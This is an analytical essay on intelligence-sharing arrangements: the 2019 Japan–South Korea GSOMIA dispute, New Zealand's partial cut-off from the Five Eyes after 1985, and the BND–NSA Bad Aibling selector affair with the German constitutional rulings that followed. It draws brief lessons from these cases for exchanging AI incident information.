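Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the country could no longer maintain simplified procedures for exports to South Korea, and denied that the change was retaliation over forced labour. At a press conference, Taro Kono, then foreign minister, called the termination a complete misjudgement (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019). Zhao rejected the ministry's denial, writing that Tokyo had in effect chosen to retaliate economically. Zhao thought both leaders expected to gain support at home by catering to popular anger.

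Neither government claimed that the other protected secrets poorly. The State Department accused the Moon government of "a serious misunderstanding" of the region's security challenges, and South Korea's foreign minister acknowledged that North Korea and China would benefit if the pact ended.

### The reversal of 22 November

The pact was due to expire at midnight on Friday 22 November. Six hours earlier, the office of President Moon Jae-in announced that South Korea would "suspend the GSOMIA termination", on the condition that it could end the pact at any time. According to Do's *S. Korea conditionally extends military pact with Japan*, Seoul also paused a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization while the two sides discussed export controls, and Tokyo "expressed its understanding" of the decision. Arab News adds that Seoul informed Japan in writing.

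South Korea put its notice of termination on hold rather than suspending the exchange, so the treaty stayed in force. A defence ministry official said the two militaries would continue to share information under it.

### Why the pact survived

American pressure probably did most to change Moon's mind. The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, raised the pact with Moon in Seoul the week before the deadline, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo discussed it with the South Korean foreign minister on the last night, according to NPR. Japan had offered only to resume talks about its export controls, not to lift them. That offer alone seems unlikely to have moved a government that had insisted for three months on a real change. Moon's critics at home said he had given in to Washington.

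But Seoul already knew in August that Washington valued the pact, and gave notice anyway. Snyder wrote at the time that the Trump administration had been unable and unwilling to do more to calm the dispute. By November, the difference was that more senior Americans were involved and the deadline was closer. American pressure also explains little about why the pact lasted through the next few years. In August 2020 Bruce Klingner, a Korea specialist at the Heritage Foundation, complained that Washington was taking a more hands-off approach, yet the pact survived that summer too.

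The notice period gave the Americans time to intervene. Without it, South Korea would have ended the treaty when public anger was at its height. Cha warned in *The Meaning of GSOMIA Termination* that the pact would then be hard to restore, given the opposition it had met in South Korea before. Seoul also used the period to bargain. On 28 August, the day Japan's whitelist decision took effect, Deputy National Security Adviser Kim Hyun-chong said that the termination could be reviewed if Japan reversed its measures, and that "the ball is in Japan's court", according to Reuters' *South Korea says regrettable that Japan's trade curbs have taken effect* (2019).

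The 90 days were disappointing as a cooling-off period, though. Moon and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe met briefly in Thailand in November, but the announced concessions came on the final day, so the deadline seems to have helped more than the time before it. The clause that gave the two governments 90 days to repair the pact also let Seoul threaten to end it every year. Brad Glosserman, a specialist on the region at Tama University in Japan, later said that ending the pact was still a viable lever for Seoul "because it is one of the few that it has", though he expected that using it would backfire.

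Moon still needed a way to stay in the pact without appearing to retreat. Withdrawing the notice while Japan's controls were in place would have been a concession. Japan Today's *Seoul faces major decision over military pact with Tokyo* reported that some Japanese analysts suggested a one-time extension. Changing the treaty's term that way would have required Japan's written consent, whereas suspending the termination needed only a message from Seoul and no public objection from Tokyo. Suspension also let Moon tell South Koreans that he could still end the pact, while Abe could tell the Japanese that they had made no concessions.

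Abe reportedly did say that, and *Cheong Wa Dae criticizes Abe remarks on GSOMIA* (Kim Yoo-chul, 2019) describes the angry response from Moon's office within two days of the deal. When a deal is worded so that both sides can claim they stood firm, it works best if neither boasts about it.

The formula was also legally vague. If Seoul's notice was on hold, Seoul could revive it and end the pact at once. If the pact had renewed itself as usual, Seoul would need to give a new notice 90 days before the next expiry. South Korea's foreign ministry took the first position in August 2020, when, Matsuo reports, its spokesman said that "the concept of extending the pact every year no longer applies". The ministry maintained that both sides had confirmed this understanding. According to Yang, the general interpretation was instead that the pact had been extended for another year. Japan's chief cabinet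 secretary said only that it was important to manage the pact with stability. Seoul never tried to end the pact, so the two governments never had to settle the question.

That vagueness saved the pact in 2019, when a clear answer would have forced one government to concede. It also left the exchange under threat for more than three years. In August 2020, a South Korean court's move to sell shares held by Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, set off new speculation that Seoul would pull out. Kathryn Botto of the Carnegie Endowment told Matsuo that concrete examples of the pact's benefits might help protect it from politics, but that the two countries had used it too little to provide good ones.

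### Normalisation, and the pact in 2026

On the day of the suspension, an aide to Moon demanded that Japan restore the trade terms in force before July 2019, and said that Seoul would "not wait too long". Seoul ended up waiting until March 2023, when Yoon Suk-yeol was president. Yoon had set out to end the forced-labour dispute, and travelled to Japan for the first summit of its kind in 12 years. Just before the meeting, the two countries' trade authorities announced the lifting of export controls, and Yoon then declared the pact fully normal, according to Asia Economy's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*.

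South Korea got a round of talks by threatening to end the pact, but Japan lifted its export controls only when the South Korean government changed course on forced labour. Many progressives thought Yoon had conceded too much. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-jung*, one opposition lawmaker said the normalised pact was "not what we wanted, but what Japan needed".

That lawmaker's party has since returned to power under President Lee Jae-myung, and the pact has lasted. Beyond the Horizon's *Japan-South Korea Relations*, a brief overview, lists it as active. The evidence for the wider relationship is better. *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Japanese defence minister visited Seoul for talks for the first time in 11 years. In September the same minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, missed a defence forum in Seoul after his visit to a controversial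 war shrine in Tokyo drew criticism from South Korea. His deputy went instead, and the two ministries reaffirmed their cooperation, as The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026) reports. This quarrel over history prevented a ministerial visit, whereas the one in 2019 nearly ended the pact.

Keeping quiet may be part of the reason. IGCC's *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan*, a commentary from a University of California institute, notes that the two countries and the United States held their fourth joint "Freedom Edge" exercise that month with little publicity, perhaps deliberately. Botto had made a similar point about 2020, when Seoul let the notice deadline pass without announcing a renewal because an announcement would have drawn political attention. The 2012 failure does not contradict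 this, because the government was then hiding the agreement itself. By 2020 the treaty was public, and officials were only avoiding publicity for its renewal.

### What it cost to go through Washington

The 2014 arrangement let Japan and South Korea share intelligence when a direct agreement was politically impossible in Seoul. It also gave both defence ministries two years of practice before the countries signed a security treaty. They exchanged intelligence almost as many times per month under the arrangement as under the treaty, though that is a crude measure of how well it worked.

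The arrangement was slower, however, because someone at the Pentagon had to receive each item, classify it again and send it on. The delay may be acceptable for an assessment of a weapons programme, but a North Korean missile can reach either country in minutes. Uchimura and Kim also criticise the arrangement because the parties used it case by case, whereas under GSOMIA one side could ask and the other would respond. They overstate the difference, since GSOMIA has no procedure for such requests and does not oblige either side to answer them. GSOMIA's advantages were a direct route between the two countries and a wider range of subjects.

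A direct treaty did not make the exchange instant either. In 2019, South Korean warships could send targeting data to American ships but not to Japanese ones, which lacked the encryption system the other two navies shared, according to Defense News (2019). In November 2022 the three countries' leaders promised to share missile warnings in real time. Yang reports that the 2014 procedure could not do this, and that one option was to expand a system the United States already had. The three governments began operating a warning link in December 2023. Much of the delay in the older route therefore seems to have come from handling each item by hand, and the quickest way to connect two parties may be through an intermediary already connected to both.

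A relay like the 2014 arrangement could carry AI evaluation results or the findings of a completed incident investigation between parties that refuse to deal with each other directly. It would be too slow for an alert that the victim needs within hours, unless the parties had agreed beforehand on what the go-between could forward without review.

The second route also made it easier for South Korea to threaten to leave the treaty, because leaving would do less damage. When Moon's government wanted to leave, it argued that South Korea could still share intelligence with Japan through Washington.

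Both allies also had to depend on Washington as the go-between, which would see everything they sent each other by this route and could delay it or refuse to pass it on. In 2026 Washington withheld some of its own intelligence about North Korea's nuclear facilities from Seoul for months, according to *Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to ‘fully normalize’* (Ji, 2026). Experts interviewed in *S. Korea-US intelligence ties may face strain* (Hwang, 2026) thought the core military exchanges were largely unaffected. Still, South Korea now has a reason to value sharing directly with Tokyo that it did not have in 2019, when its government presented sharing through Washington as the safe alternative.

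## The Five Eyes and New Zealand's partial exclusion after 1985

The Five Eyes is an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies that intercept foreign communications. Its two founders promised to share everything except what they declared exempt, whereas the pact between Japan and South Korea only protects whatever either side chooses to send. In 1985 New Zealand refused to admit an American warship, and the United States retaliated by reducing New Zealand's access to intelligence without expelling it from the group.

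### Sharing unless someone objects

Britain and the United States signed the agreement on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime cooperation, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) introduction to the papers it has declassified. The rules on exchange barely changed between a draft, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), and an amended version, NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955).

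The two sides exchange the products of six kinds of work: collecting messages, acquiring communications documents and equipment, analysing traffic patterns, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and learning how foreign communications organisations operate. "Foreign" excludes the United States and the Commonwealth. The exchange is "unrestricted on all work undertaken" unless one party asks to exclude something and the other agrees.

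The rule for methods and techniques is looser. Either party may withhold a method or technique without the other's agreement when its "special interests so require", but it must give notice and describe what it is withholding well enough, in its own opinion, to convey the significance. An explanatory note from the negotiations, NSA (1945), shows that the drafters deliberately separated products from methods. The separation makes sense because a leaked translation may expose one source, while a leaked codebreaking method can endanger every message it can decrypt.

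The 1946 agreement required a partner that held back a method to say so, whereas an ordinary information-security agreement requires no explanation from a partner that sends nothing. In the game in the first section, this rule raises *m*, the chance that the other side recognises withholding. A party could still break the rule by staying silent, but other provisions made that harder. The amended text required each side to supply its material "continuously, currently, and without request", and gave liaison officers normally unrestricted access to the parts of the other's agency that produced the intelligence, except those that held exempt material. AI developers could copy the notice rule at little risk. A company could tell its competitors how serious an attack on its safeguards was, and that it was withholding the details, without explaining how the attack worked.

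The partners were also careful about specialisation, one of the dangers Walsh identified. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* compares the working rules of 1946 and 1948. The later rules reject any fixed division of labour, since each agency might need to move its staff to other work. They allow informal divisions, but a party that has to drop a task must tell the other as soon as possible. If it hands the task over, it must try to keep intercepting anything the other cannot.

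Either party can end the 1946 agreement at any time by giving notice, with no set waiting period. On paper, this is a weaker safeguard than the 90 days that helped save the Japanese–Korean pact. The agreement has still lasted 80 years, probably because the agencies' work became too intertwined to separate easily.

### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

This agreement had a strict third-party rule. Neither side could tell an outsider that the agreement existed, or deal with an outsider on its subject without the other side's consent, and each had to share the results of any such dealings with the other. The drafters exempted Britain's Dominions, which then included Canada, Australia and New Zealand, by making them neither parties nor third parties. Britain only had to keep Washington informed of its arrangements with them. Washington needed British approval to deal with Australia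 or New Zealand, but only had to ask for Britain's views before dealing with Canada.

This status applied only to signals intelligence. Another agreement on exchanged information, approved in August 1948 and published by the U.S. State Department, treated Britain, the Dominions and India as separate nations.

Canada made its own arrangement with Washington, although in January 1947 its representative, G. G. Crean, did not quite see the need for one, according to minutes of USCIB, the American board that oversaw this work. Crean proposed terms in a May 1949 letter (Communications Security Establishment, *CANUSA Agreement*, 1949). Each side would send translations and summaries on request, or when it thought the other would be interested, and could refuse if it judged that release would harm its national interest. These terms were much closer to ordinary liaison than to the British–American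 default. But Crean proposed full exchange for the analysis of traffic patterns, so that the two countries could reassign their listening stations quickly in an emergency. Even very close partners thus chose to share some kinds of information by default and others only on request or when one side thought the other would be interested.

Australia and New Zealand joined the arrangement through a centre in Melbourne that they staffed jointly with Britain. The centre's exchanges with the NSA were to be "complete in scope", but either agency could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. Britain and the United States also agreed not to pass each other's reports to a Dominion without the originator's consent, unless they arranged otherwise. If these two rules from the 1950s still applied in 1985, they allowed Washington to stop sending material to New Zealand and to prevent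 Britain from forwarding it.

Accounts differ on when Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the Five Eyes. Filer (2019), in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*, a history based partly on New Zealand's intelligence papers, writes that Britain and the United States had recognised all three as collaborators by July 1948. The NSA dates Canada's entry to 1948 and that of Australia and New Zealand to 1956.

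### What New Zealand supplied

New Zealand was the junior member, and for three decades it dealt with the American agencies through Australia and Britain. In 1977 it set up the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), and in 1980 the United States approved direct relations between the GCSB and the NSA. In a paper from the period, quoted by Filer, the GCSB judged that New Zealand would never be able to meet all its own intelligence needs. New Zealand therefore had to contribute something the other members wanted.

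Part of that contribution was staff. For *Secret Power*, a book on the GCSB, the journalist Nicky Hager interviewed more than 50 people from intelligence and related fields. Hager (1996) describes a building in Melbourne from which New Zealanders helped run a listening station in Hong Kong between 1981 and 1991. Britain had paid to move the station to its new site in Hong Kong, and Australians were in charge. American military satellites carried the intercepted signals to Melbourne, and most of the intelligence went to the NSA. One GCSB employee estimated that New Zealanders made up 90% of the intercept officers in the early years. Their share later fell to about half.

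In Wellington, about a third of the GCSB's analysts worked on Japanese diplomatic messages. Until 1989, all of these messages came from overseas stations, and the analysts decoded them with programs the NSA had written. If New Zealand had been expelled, the NSA would therefore have lost analysts, and a station that served three of its allies would have been short of staff.

### What Washington cut

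David Lange's Labour government took office in 1984 promising to make New Zealand nuclear-free. Early the next year it refused entry to the USS *Buchanan*, which could carry nuclear weapons. According to *Chapter One* of Hager's book, a State Department official, William Brown, met Lange in Los Angeles on 27 February 1985 and read out a list of reprisals. The press reported that the United States had severed all intelligence ties. Sir Ewan Jamieson, then New Zealand's chief of defence staff, later wrote that the flow of American information "was terminated".

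In September 1986 the United States also suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between those two countries and Australia. It called New Zealand "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history. New Zealand's nuclear ban was only government policy at the time, and a later cabinet could have dropped it without a vote. ADST presents the suspension as a response to the country's nuclear-free law, but Parliament did not pass that law until 1987.

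The reprisals varied a great deal from one kind of cooperation to another.

| Kind of cooperation | What happened after February 1985 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Military exercises and exchanges | Washington ended them | *Chapter One* |
| Intelligence from American military sources | Washington cut it considerably | *Chapter One* |
| American signals intelligence | Accounts conflict: "significantly reduced", or mostly uninterrupted | Filer; *Chapter One* |
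| American content in other members' reports | The NSA asked the other members to leave it out | Filer |
| Allied signals-intelligence conference on the Far East | The organisers excluded the GCSB | Filer |
| New Zealand's liaison officer at the NSA | Stayed, largely unaffected | *Chapter One* |
| NSA officer working inside the GCSB | Stayed until 1987 | *Chapter One* |
| New Zealanders operating the Hong Kong station | Continued until 1991 | Hager |
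| New Zealand's interception for its allies | Continued | Filer |

### How much signals intelligence kept flowing

Hager's informants in the GCSB's communications centre said that hundreds of allied reports still arrived every day. The only change they noticed was that the marks showing each report's origin and destination had disappeared. The marks returned when the public argument died down. Hager inferred that someone in Washington did not want any proof that American intelligence was still reaching Wellington.

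Filer's account is harsher. The United States significantly reduced New Zealand's access, and sources of another researcher, Alexandra Neems, said the NSA asked the remaining members to strip American material from what they sent New Zealand. Colin Hanson, the GCSB's first director, wrote in a draft history that the agency "came close to completely unravelling". "Powerful voices" in Washington wanted to break off all intelligence ties, and the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, was among the officials who argued against it. In a foreword to Hager's book, Lange also recalled the allies "withholding from us the benefits of others' intelligence".

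Neither side of this disagreement is neutral or fully informed. Hanson had built the GCSB and may have exaggerated how close it came to collapse. Hager opposed much of what the alliance did, and acknowledged that even the best-informed sources knew about no more than 5–10% of the subjects in the book. Lange knew only what reached him as prime minister, and some information evidently did not.

Two documents from the time give some evidence of how far the GCSB was cut off. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985, the GCSB asked the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to monitor certain Paris telephones. Filer, who cites the agency's annual report for this, doesn't record whether they agreed, but the request suggests that the GCSB was still in working contact with the NSA five months after the reprisals. The security writer Bruce Schneier,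 in *New Zealand Espionage History*, quotes a press account of a top secret GCSB report found among Lange's papers. According to the report, most of the raw traffic the agency worked on came from "GCHQ/NSA sources". This is hard to reconcile with an agency cut off from its allies, but it doesn't separate the American share from the British one.

Jamieson's "terminated" is therefore almost certainly wrong for signals intelligence. *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, also states that the GCSB continued in the five-nation network. The other two accounts may both be largely right. The daily reports that Hager described included a weekly list of every Libyan student in Britain, and Wellington's small agencies did not have time to read all the reports. Washington could have withheld the most useful ones while still sending many others. The volume also did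 not guarantee a warning when New Zealand needed one, since the GCSB apparently received none before the *Rainbow Warrior* bombing.

### Why the cut was partial

When one side of a two-party exchange stops sending, the other gets nothing, but after the American cut New Zealand could still receive intelligence from Britain, Canada and Australia. Under originator control, Washington could ask those three to leave out American material, but it had no say over the intelligence they had collected themselves.

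The shared systems were harder to divide. To remove New Zealand from the Hong Kong operation, the United States would have had to persuade Australia to send home much of the workforce, and then accept less intelligence about China and the Soviet Union. The people who would have lost that intelligence also had influence in Washington, as Faurer's intervention shows. No comparable group defended South Korea's infrequent exchanges with Japan.

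The game in the first section can also show what partners gain and lose by limiting a cut. Suppose that cheating costs a party only a fraction *f* of its later gains, not all of them. The condition on *w*, the weight it gives to the next round, then becomes

*w* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *f*(*b* − *c*)).

With the earlier values, *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.4 if the cut is total. It rises to 0.57 if the cut removes half the gains and to 0.73 if it removes a quarter. A partial cut is therefore a poor deterrent against withholding or leaking. It works much better in a dispute about something else, because a government can show displeasure while both sides keep most of the gains from the exchange. A partial cut suited New Zealand's case because the offence had nothing to do with how the country handled secrets.

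The same connections that protected the exchange also weakened political control of it. From 1984 to 1987 an NSA officer, Glen Singleton, directed policy and planning inside the GCSB, and according to *Chapter One* not even the prime minister knew. Lange wrote in the foreword to Hager's book that only the book had revealed New Zealand's commitment to "an international integrated electronic network". The problem continued after the Cold War. Declassified Australia's *Secret U.S. Military Spying Operation Hidden from Government in New Zealand* (2024) reports that in March 2024 New Zealand's intelligence watchdog found that the GCSB had hosted a system supporting American military operations for nearly a decade without the government's knowledge.

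Hager argued that only secrecy let the intelligence alliance survive the break over nuclear ships. That is plausible, given how easily South Koreans could target a published treaty with a renewal date. But elected leaders cannot weigh the risks of an exchange they have never heard of. An AI incident exchange that relied on the same secrecy would also struggle to win the trust of the public it was supposed to protect.

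### Whether the sanction worked

Washington failed to get its ships back into New Zealand's ports, if that was its aim. New Zealand turned the policy into law in 1987, and Hager notes that the conservative National Party did not dare to reverse it. New Zealand reportedly regained full intelligence access only in 2009, with the law still in force.

Washington could have made the stronger threat of cutting New Zealand off completely. According to Filer, the GCSB acknowledged that it could not sustain the burden on its own stations if it lost all American help with collection. A complete cut might have put pressure on Lange, but it would also have hurt the NSA and its other partners, and it might have failed anyway because the nuclear-free policy was popular.

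The partial cut seems to have made New Zealand a larger contributor. Lange's government gave the GCSB more money and staff in response, and in 1989 the agency opened a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications. In the foreword, Lange mentions building the station together with the allies' reprisals. The sanction should not get all the credit, however. Hager thought the NSA had probably asked for new satellite stations in the South Pacific at a meeting of the five agencies in Wellington, a few months before the *Buchanan* dispute came to a head.

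*Chapter One* argues instead that Washington punished New Zealand publicly mainly to warn other countries, but considered the intelligence alliance too valuable to interrupt. This explains the public reprisals and quiet cooperation better than the idea that Washington expected Lange to back down. An ally considering a similar ban would have read that New Zealand had lost its intelligence ties, and could not have known how much intelligence was still arriving. On this account, removing the origin marks from the reports preserved the warning to other countries by hiding the continued cooperation.

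It is much harder to show that the warning worked. That would require evidence that a government considered banning American ships and dropped the idea because of what had happened to New Zealand, and few governments would put that on record. The warning also depended on keeping secret how much intelligence New Zealand still received, which Hager's sources eventually revealed.

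## Germany and the US National Security Agency: public backlash, parliament and the courts

Like David Lange in New Zealand, members of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, learned from outsiders how closely their country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was working with the NSA. The BND had been searching intercepted communications on behalf of the NSA, and some of the search terms belonged to European governments and companies. When parliament demanded the list of search terms, the German government refused because the United States had not consented. Germany's highest court accepted that refusal in 2016, but in 2020 it required oversight that a foreign partner could not block.

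### What the 2002 memorandum provided

American forces set up a listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, in 1952 and gave it up in 2004. The BND and the NSA had already agreed on its replacement in a memorandum of 28 April 2002, which, with later annexes, created a joint project to intercept international satellite communications. The best public account of the memorandum's terms is Kurt Graulich's report to the Bundestag (2015). Graulich, a former federal judge, took the technical description of the station from the BND.

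The BND took over the antennas and other equipment. In return, it ran search terms from the NSA and passed on the results, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015), a summary of Graulich's findings on the blog Electrospaces. Both services expected to save money and learn from each other's technology. A German led the joint unit, and the American staff had no access to the BND's internal networks. Most of the Americans left in May 2012, and BND staff continued the work under the same memorandum.

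The memorandum bound both services to German and American law. It also prohibited circular swaps, in which each service collects what the other may not legally collect for itself. For much of Europe, it allowed surveillance only on a limited range of subjects. Graulich concluded that this ruled out systematic surveillance of European governments, and that any European target needed a specific justification.

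He compared the memorandum to a contract for carrying someone else's messages. The BND was responsible for running the station and the NSA for the search terms it supplied, as long as they stayed within the agreed limits. This division gave the BND less reason to ask what the NSA was looking for.

### How the search terms and filters worked

A satellite link carries many people's communications at once, so the station's computers picked out only messages whose content or technical data contained a search term, called a selector. Most selectors were phone numbers, email addresses or similar identifiers, because a word like "bomb" would have matched too many irrelevant messages. An email address can appear in several encodings, so the system turned each address into as many as 20 selectors. By 2013 the NSA had reportedly supplied about 690,000 telephone selectors and 7.8 million internet selectors.

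BND staff checked the selectors by hand until June 2008, when an automatic filter called DAFIS took over. It had three stages.

| Stage | What it was designed to block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selectors with obvious German features, such as the dialling code +49 or an address ending in .de | Missed Germans who used foreign email services |
| 2 | Foreign-looking identifiers that the BND knew belonged to Germans or other protected people | Staff added identifiers only when they came across them |
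| 3 | Selectors that conflicted with "German interests" | Nobody had defined the term |

DAFIS also checked the intercepted messages, so that the BND could discard a message if the person at the other end was protected.

The BND still could not tell whether the NSA had a permissible reason for a search. Telephone selectors had a description field, but only NSA staff could see the descriptions of internet selectors. The BND therefore could not check whether a search for a European ministry's email address concerned a subject the memorandum allowed. Purpose limits are standard in intelligence agreements, but this one was nearly useless for internet searches because the BND ran them without being able to see their purpose.

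### From Snowden's leaks to the halt of 2015

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began to reveal the scale of the agency's surveillance. German media then reported that the NSA's targets included officials and companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. That October, after reports that the NSA had targeted her phone, Chancellor Angela Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable.

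By then the BND had searched its own databases. In August 2013 one employee found almost 2,000 active email selectors that looked politically sensitive. Another found more than 10,000 that belonged to government bodies in 18 EU countries. The BND deactivated them, and in November its president ordered the removal of all email addresses with European country endings.

In March 2014 the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry, which worked until 2017. But the head of the Chancellery did not tell parliament's standing oversight panel until April 2015 that the BND might have helped the NSA spy on German and European targets for years, according to *Who can keep the German secret services in check?* (Wetzling, 2015). Members of the G 10 Commission, which authorises surveillance that affects Germans' privacy, complained that the Chancellery had deceived them.

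The committee wanted to see the selectors that the BND had rejected. As a compromise, the government proposed that Graulich examine them and report back without naming individual targets. He produced separate classified versions of his report for the Chancellery and the committee, and a 263-page public version that is sanitised but unusually informative.

The main list held 39,082 selectors that the BND rejected between 2005 and March 2015. If each phone number or address is counted only once, regardless of how many encodings it had, 62% belonged to government bodies of EU member states and another 7% to EU institutions. Among the email addresses of European governments, 87% had been active for more than 100 days before the BND blocked them. About 250 selectors related to Germans had also been active for a time, in breach of both the memorandum and German law. A separate list held 74 telephone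 selectors that the BND had found in late 2005 for the aerospace company EADS and the helicopter maker Eurocopter.

Graulich called the broad targeting of European governments a severe breach of the memorandum, but his evidence does not show how much the NSA learned from it. The station intercepted satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan, so searching for a European official's address would mostly have found messages to or from those places. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* suggests that these contacts may have been what the NSA wanted. Graulich did not know the NSA's reasons, so he also could not say whether its interest in companies was economic espionage. A list of rejected selectors does not show what was among the millions that passed the filter, so opposition members asked for an examination of all of them.

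In May 2015 the BND suspended its use of the NSA's internet selectors because they came without justifications. The memorandum stayed in force, and the BND apparently continued to use the telephone selectors. This suspension was better designed than Seoul's threat to leave its pact with Tokyo, because it stopped only the part of the exchange that had gone wrong, and the NSA could remove the reason for it by supplying the missing justifications.

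### Why the court let the government refuse in 2016

The two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court in September 2015. In its *Order of 13 October 2016*, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted several of their arguments but ruled for the government.

The judges agreed that the constitution gives a committee of inquiry the right to gather evidence, and that this right extended in principle to the selector lists. A promise to a foreign government could not override that right, because international agreements rank below the constitution. The government had not satisfied it by sending an expert, Graulich, because he was not working for the committee. He had a contract with the Chancellery and met its staff every week.

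But the constitution also makes the government responsible for security and foreign relations, and the judges accepted that German intelligence depends on foreign partners. They therefore weighed the committee's right against the damage disclosure might do to cooperation with the United States.

Much depended on whether the committee was a third party under the third-party rule. The judges concluded that it was, because the United States had expressly taken that position and, in their view, the supplier decides whom it considers a third party. The opposition could argue that each country knew the other's intelligence services answered to parliamentary overseers, and so might be taken to have accepted that those overseers would see shared material. The recipient must make reasonable efforts to get the supplier's consent, and the German government had tried and failed to get it.

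The judges gave the government wide discretion to assess the likely damage from handing over the lists. The government had told them that the United States had already taken some steps in response to the affair and had announced further consequences if Germany released them. Critics argued that Germany should change the terms of such cooperation, or even end it, if it could not be reconciled with parliamentary oversight. The judges answered that Germany could lose essential knowledge about terrorism and other threats for a long time.

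Finally, they found that the committee had received enough other information to do its work, including the number and types of rejected selectors and Graulich's report. They thought the names of the targets were mainly of general political interest.

This last step is the least convincing. Without the names, the committee could not check Graulich's classifications, and he had worked through the lists with BND experts. Letting the supplier decide who may see its material also creates a conflict of interest when the investigation concerns the supplier's own conduct. The United States had legitimate secrets to protect, but it also had an interest in hiding a breach of the memorandum.

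The G 10 Commission also failed to obtain the list. It had brought its own case, which the court rejected on technical grounds, as the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016) reports. The court therefore did not decide whether a body that already worked in secret had a stronger claim to the list than a committee of politicians.

### What the court required in 2020

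Before 2016 the BND based its surveillance of foreign communications on a general clause describing its tasks. The Bundestag then passed a law with specific rules for this surveillance and for cooperation with foreign services. It also added another oversight body, which Wetzling's *Weiter unzureichend* criticised as too weak.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, a different panel of judges found central parts of the law unconstitutional. The judges held that the fundamental rights in the German constitution restrict the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad, contrary to the assumption behind the law. This case concerned the rights of the people under surveillance rather than parliament's right to evidence, which was the issue in the 2016 case.

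People abroad rarely learn that the BND has intercepted their messages, so they can rarely sue. The judges concluded that independent oversight had to make up for this. They required a court-like body whose members are as independent as judges and whose decisions bind the BND, and an administrative body that can examine any part of the process on its own initiative. Both must have access to all documents.

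This access would be of little use if the BND could withhold everything that came from abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore ruled that the third-party rule must not obstruct oversight. It reasoned that the rule has no fixed definition of a third party. Whether an overseer counts as one depends on how a country organises its oversight body and on what the intelligence services have agreed, both of which Germany can influence.

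The overseers therefore had to be independent, strictly bound to secrecy and separate from parliament, so that foreign services would have less reason to object to them. The government also had to change its agreements with those services so that the overseers no longer counted as third parties. The judges pointed to Britain, where oversight bodies have full access to the documents they need.

The judgment did not overrule the 2016 decision. Germany remained bound by the promises it had made, and the Bundestag's committees gained no right to foreign material. The judges also allowed limits on what the new overseers could tell parliament. However, the overseers must be able to raise their criticisms there in abstract form, and therefore in public.

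The judgment also addressed the failures at Bad Aibling. A partner that wants the BND to run its search terms must explain why. The BND must check the terms and the results for people who need special protection, such as journalists or dissidents, and inspect samples by hand while the automatic filters are not reliable enough. It remains responsible for the data it collects, even when a partner chose the terms. This largely removes the division of responsibility that Graulich had found in the memorandum.

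### The Independent Control Council

The Bundestag responded in 2021 with a new BND law that created the Independent Control Council, which combines the two required forms of oversight. Its court-like part reviews important steps in the BND's surveillance of foreign communications, and its administrative part can spot-check the whole process.

In early 2024, the council's remit still covered only the BND's technical surveillance and its hacking of foreigners' devices abroad, according to Wetzling (2024) in *Bedingt kontrollfähig*. Wetzling recommended extending the remit to other methods of gathering intelligence and giving the council more ways to report on its work.

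On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a much larger reform that gives the intelligence services new powers and moves their oversight to the council, Hausding (2026) reports in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*. The government's bill provided for court-like control of both the domestic intelligence service and the BND, according to Rath (2026) in *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*.

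Critics think the reform will weaken oversight, as Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argued in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026). The council's president, Josef Hoch, disagreed in an interview with Rath (2026), *Geheimdienstreform*, and described the council's control as more effective than a court's. Hoch is not a neutral judge of the council, but he has a point about foreign material, because an ordinary court might count as a third party and the council exists partly to avoid that problem.

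Relying on one trusted overseer is risky because the government can use it to exclude others, leaving few outsiders able to discover what it misses. When the BND denied the current data protection commissioner access to some information, the Chancellery rejected the commissioner's objection by citing the council's primacy, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner could not sue for access. Parliament's access is also limited. Two experts told it in 2021 that its oversight panel may not review the council's individual cases, according to a paper by the Bundestag's research service.

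### Is secrecy towards overseers the price of foreign intelligence?

Intelligence services have a reasonable argument for keeping foreign material from overseers, because every additional reader may leak it and a supplier that fears leaks will send less. But the strength of this argument depends on the reader. In the first section's game, a 10% risk of a leak meant that each side had to give the next round a weight of at least 0.4. A small, security-cleared council that raised the risk to 11% would increase the required weight only to 0.43. A parliamentary committee in the middle of a public scandal might raise the risk to 30%, where sharing stopped being worthwhile. On these assumptions, one could accept the government's refusal in 2016 and still support the 2020 judgment.

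Britain's experience also suggests that letting overseers read the files harms cooperation with Washington less than the German government claimed. British overseers can read them, and Britain has remained one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain contributes more to the exchange than Germany does and Washington may therefore tolerate more oversight there.

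The Bad Aibling case gives considerable support to the opposing argument that secrecy lets intelligence services escape the law. The BND found the EADS and Eurocopter numbers in 2005, but most of the European government addresses stayed active until after Snowden's leaks, and newspapers did more to stop the practice than the official overseers.

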